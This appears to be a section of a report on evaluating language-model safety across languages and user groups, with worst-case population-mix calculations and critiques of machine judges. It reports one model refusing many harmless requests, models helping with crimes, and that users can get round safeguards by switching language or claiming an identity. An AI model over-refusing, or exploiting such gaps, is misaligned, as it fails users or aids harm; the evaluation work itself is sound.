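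They also report that responses to the same prompt received the same label in every language only 12.8% of the time. The rate of unsafe responses could still be the same in every language. If a model responded unsafely to a different fifth of the prompts in each language, the labels would often differ between languages, but the overall rate would be 20% under any mix of languages.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success rates, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful response, by language for eight models. The worst language depends on the model. Olmo-32B, an open-weight model, has a rate of 26.8% in Belarusian and 2.8% in Amharic, while a model labelled Ap1.5-8B has 0.9% in Belarusian and 17.2% in Amharic. Almost no attacks succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, but it also refused many harmless requests in every language. A test that limits only unsafe responses would not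 detect these refusals, and would pass a model that refused every request.

Differences in unsafe response rates between languages have nearly disappeared in some of the stronger recent models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test, MultiJail, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. The original test had found more unsafe responses in languages with little training data. For all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the average unsafe rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within one percentage point of the average in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. If the mix within each set of languages stayed the same, shifting use from one set to the other could therefore change the overall rate by at most one percentage point. An individual language could still have a much higher unsafe rate than its set's average.

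*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the maximum safety score of 1.00 in English and across four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four. Because English makes up a quarter of the four-language set, the other three languages must average about 0.49, so the gap between English and the other languages is larger than the difference between the two reported scores.

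Smaller models can give unsafe responses much more often in other languages than in English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B responded unsafely to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. The samples for individual languages are too small to use in a worst-case test. One rate for Yoruba, 24%, is based on six responses that a machine labelled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker checked.

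### A worked example with three languages

Suppose an operator offers Olmo-32B to people who write in Chinese, Bengali or Arabic. The unsafe rates below come from *How I Aligned Your Model*. The current shares and the bounds are illustrative.

| Language | Published unsafe rate | Current share (illustrative) | Lower limit (illustrative) | Upper limit (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.1% | 70% | 50% | 85% |
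| Bengali | 15.5% | 20% | 10% | 35% |
| Arabic | 17.2% | 10% | 5% | 25% |

At the current mix, the overall rate is 0.7 × 1.1% + 0.2 × 15.5% + 0.1 × 17.2% = 5.6%. To find the worst mix, the evaluator starts from the lower limits, which leave 35% of requests to assign. Arabic has the highest rate and takes 20 points, which brings it to its upper limit. Bengali takes the other 15. The worst-case mix is 50% Chinese, 25% Bengali and 25% Arabic, with a rate of

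0.50 × 1.1% + 0.25 × 15.5% + 0.25 × 17.2% = 8.7%.

With a tolerance of 8%, the model is acceptable today but fails the worst-case test.

The same bounds give a different worst mix for Llama-70B, another model in the table, whose rates are 0.5% in Chinese, 9.8% in Bengali and 1.2% in Arabic. Bengali has the highest rate, so its share is raised to the upper bound before Arabic's is increased. The worst case is 3.9%, at 50% Chinese, 35% Bengali and 15% Arabic. For Qwen-27B, the published rate is zero in all three languages, so the mix does not affect the estimate.

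The published rates cover only harmful prompts, so the shares in the calculation must be shares of harmful requests. An operator is more likely to have bounds on each language's share of all messages, and would then need to know how common harmful requests are in each language. If they were twice as common among Chinese messages as among Bengali or Arabic ones, the worst case for Olmo-32B would fall from 8.7% to 6.2%, and the model would pass.

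The printed percentages are consistent with samples of 187 Chinese, 193 Bengali and 163 Arabic prompts. With samples of that size, the 95% upper confidence bound at the worst mix is about 10.5%, so the model would fail even with a tolerance of 10% once sampling error is included.

### Who is asking

Researchers can see what language a request is in, but to compare users they usually have to invent them. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used court judgments from China and the United States to build 5,747 requests for help with committing a crime or escaping blame for one. They changed the user's stated identity by inserting phrases such as "As a woman", kept the rest of the request the same, and counted a response as safe if it gave no help.

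Without a stated identity, GPT-4o responded safely to about 57% of the requests in each country's set. Wang and colleagues chart the safety rates by identity and print confidence intervals for the differences:

| Difference in safety rate | Setting | Model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White minus non-White users | US | GPT-4o | 2.7 to 6.5 points |
| White minus non-White users | US | o3-mini | 2.0 to 5.4 points |
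| Young adults minus elderly users | China | GPT-4o | 4.2 to 7.2 points |
| Young adults minus elderly users | China | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 to 6.7 points |
| Religious minus non-religious users | China | GPT-4o | 3.3 to 7.3 points |
| Religious minus non-religious users | US | GPT-4o | 2.2 to 6.1 points |

Differences between men and women were not statistically significant in either country, and neither were differences between age groups in the US.

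The differences between groups are enough to calculate how far a change of mix could move the overall unsafe rate. If elderly people replaced young adults in 20% of the Chinese requests, GPT-4o's unsafe rate would rise by at most about 1.4 points, using the upper end of the interval for the difference between the two groups. The choice of model makes a far larger difference, with safety rates on the Chinese requests ranging from 15% for Magistral to 83% for Llama-3.1.

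This design isolates a model's reaction to a label, but the worst-case test needs the rate of unsafe responses to the requests each group actually sends. Elderly people may ask for help with crime less often than young adults, or ask about different crimes. They could then receive unsafe responses less often than young adults, even though the model is more willing to help someone who claims to be old.

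The same response can also be safe for one user and dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money without saying who was asking. Another model, o3, then scored each response from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular person described in a profile. People with experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles. Those of the most vulnerable users combined several problems, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

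The responses scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user. The same responses scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. Scores for users with low vulnerability were 5 to 6. For users with medium vulnerability, health advice scored about 4 and financial advice scored close to the generic score.

An evaluator with only the generic scores would enter a 5 for every group and conclude that the mix of users did not matter. With the profile-based scores, the average falls by 0.2 to 0.3 points whenever highly vulnerable people replace low-vulnerability people in a tenth of the user population. These are severity scores rather than rates, but the test can use them because H can record how bad a response is.

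Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and another used those that ordinary users said they were most likely to mention. Neither version eliminated the gap between the generic and profile-based scores. A benchmark whose prompts contain a few realistic personal details can therefore miss much of the risk to vulnerable users.

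*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) simulated whole conversations based on 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to severe harm, such as suicide or psychosis. GPT-5 turned these cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and wrote the users' messages. Four models responded, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each response improved the situation, worsened it or did neither.

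With neutral responses excluded, the odds that a response improved the situation were 23.5% lower for elderly users than for other adults. For example, if 60% of responses to other adults improved the situation, about 53% of responses to elderly users would. Low-income users had 29% higher odds of an improvement than high-income users, so disadvantaged users did not always get worse responses.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that demographic factors explained only 3.1% of the outcomes, while the model, the type of harm and the stage of the crisis explained 96.1%. These are probably shares of the variation that all these factors explain together, because such coarse factors could hardly account for 99% of yes-or-no outcomes. The population mix can matter even if demographic factors explain little of the variation. If half of the users were elderly and half were other adults, a difference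 between rates of 53% for the elderly and 60% for the others would account for less than 1% of the variation in outcomes. But the overall rate would be seven points lower in an entirely elderly population than in one with no elderly users.

GPT-5's responses improved the situation 87% of the time on average, compared with 26% for Sao10K Euryale, a model popular for role-play. Across the four models, 77% of non-neutral responses about depression were improvements, compared with 45% about homicide. A change in the types of crisis that users bring to a service could therefore matter more than a change in their ages, so an evaluator could start by defining T as the type of crisis.

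The simulated users are a serious weakness in this study. GPT-5 wrote their messages in advance, so the users could not calm down, argue or leave in response to the model. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because the 125,715 responses in the regression came from only 2,160 scenarios, and responses within one conversation are not independent.

### Whom the text is about

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models with English prompts. One of their datasets, ToxiGen, has toxic and harmless prompts about 13 groups. They measured how often a model refused and how often it produced harmful text in response to a toxic prompt. For Airavata, a model from India, the rate of harmful text ranged from 2.6% for prompts about Asian people to 9.0% for prompts about people with mental disabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate stayed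 between 0.04% and 0.20%, so the mix of groups in the prompts could hardly affect the overall rate.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect disabled people least. Their table supports this for Airavata but not in general. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate of unsafe responses, 0.05%, on prompts about mental disability and its highest, 0.59%, on prompts about Jewish people.

Their analysis of refusals is useful because it removes a distortion that can affect any raw comparison between groups. Suppose a model refuses 30% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whoever they are about. If 60% of a benchmark's prompts about one group are toxic and only 40% of those about another, the model refuses 20% of the prompts about the first group and 15% of those about the second. The gap comes entirely from the benchmark. To remove it, Al Hasan and Biswas reweight each group's prompts to the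 same proportion of toxic ones:

adjusted refusal rate for group c = Σₜ Pr(refusal | c, t) · Pr(t),

where t is "toxic" or "harmless" and Pr(t) is its frequency in the whole benchmark. This is the reweighting that the worst-case test uses, with toxicity as the shifting attribute.

Llama-3-8B's raw refusal rate was 1.16 points above its adjusted rate for prompts about physical disability and 0.96 points below it for prompts about women. Comparing the raw rates would therefore misstate the difference between these groups by about 2.1 points.

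The adjusted rates may not be right for a deployed model, however, because they assume that half of the prompts about every group are toxic, as in ToxiGen as a whole. If real users' prompts about some groups are toxic more often than their prompts about others, the evaluator should define T as the combination of group and toxicity and put bounds on each combination.

### Machine judges

All of the rates by group above depend on a model or other software to judge which responses are unsafe. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models label the same responses. The two judges almost always agreed about refusals, but for harmful text from Llama-3.1-8B, the first gave a rate of 0.11% and the second 1.12%. With a tolerance of 0.5%, Llama-3.1-8B would pass under the first judge and fail under the second.

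A person also checked 50 cases in which the judges disagreed. The person reportedly agreed with one judge in 47 cases and with the other in 41, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels in all 50. The check therefore can't show which judge is more accurate.

A judge whose errors differ between groups is worse than one that is uniformly strict or lenient, because it can change which group the evaluator fills first. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 20% in both Hindi and Nepali, but the judge misses 10% of unsafe responses in Hindi and 30% in Nepali. The measured rates are then 18% and 14%, and the search wrongly moves users towards Hindi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found some sign of this problem in GPT-4o, whose agreement with human labels was 0.69 in Hindi and 0.57 in Nepali, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In a separate check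 of 400 responses, GPT-4o labelled 33 unsafe responses as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe, so its unsafe rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

Human checks were more reassuring in Wang and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o's safety labels matched those of legal experts at least 96% of the time in both countries. But those labels covered a narrower question, whether the response gave any help with a crime. Kempermann and colleagues made no formal comparison with human judgments, which would have required doctors and financial advisers to rate the responses.

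### Users who adapt and models that change

The assumption that inputs within each group stay the same is harder to defend for a chatbot than for a model that reads exam scores, because chatbot users decide what to ask. If a service that Arabic-speaking students use for homework becomes popular with their parents, the share of requests in Arabic might rise only a little while their content changes greatly. A sample of requests from a trial with the new users would be better evidence than a translated benchmark.

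People who want harmful help can also switch to whichever group gets it most easily. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri point out that a user might get around a model's safeguards by switching languages, and Wang and colleagues warn that a user could claim an identity that makes the model more compliant. In the worked example, if everyone who made harmful requests made them in Arabic, Olmo-32B's rate would be 17.2% instead of 8.7%. Bounds based on the languages people normally use would not protect against this. For deliberate misuse, the evaluator should compare the tolerance with the highest group rate instead of the rate under the worst mix.

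Developers also replace language models quickly. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o Mini, which both have successors. *ROK-FORTRESS* shows that a known weakness can shrink quickly, as the gap between languages found by MultiJail had almost disappeared in the frontier models of 2025 and 2026. Old results can still help an evaluator decide which languages and users to sample, but the rates in the calculation have to come from the version that people will use.
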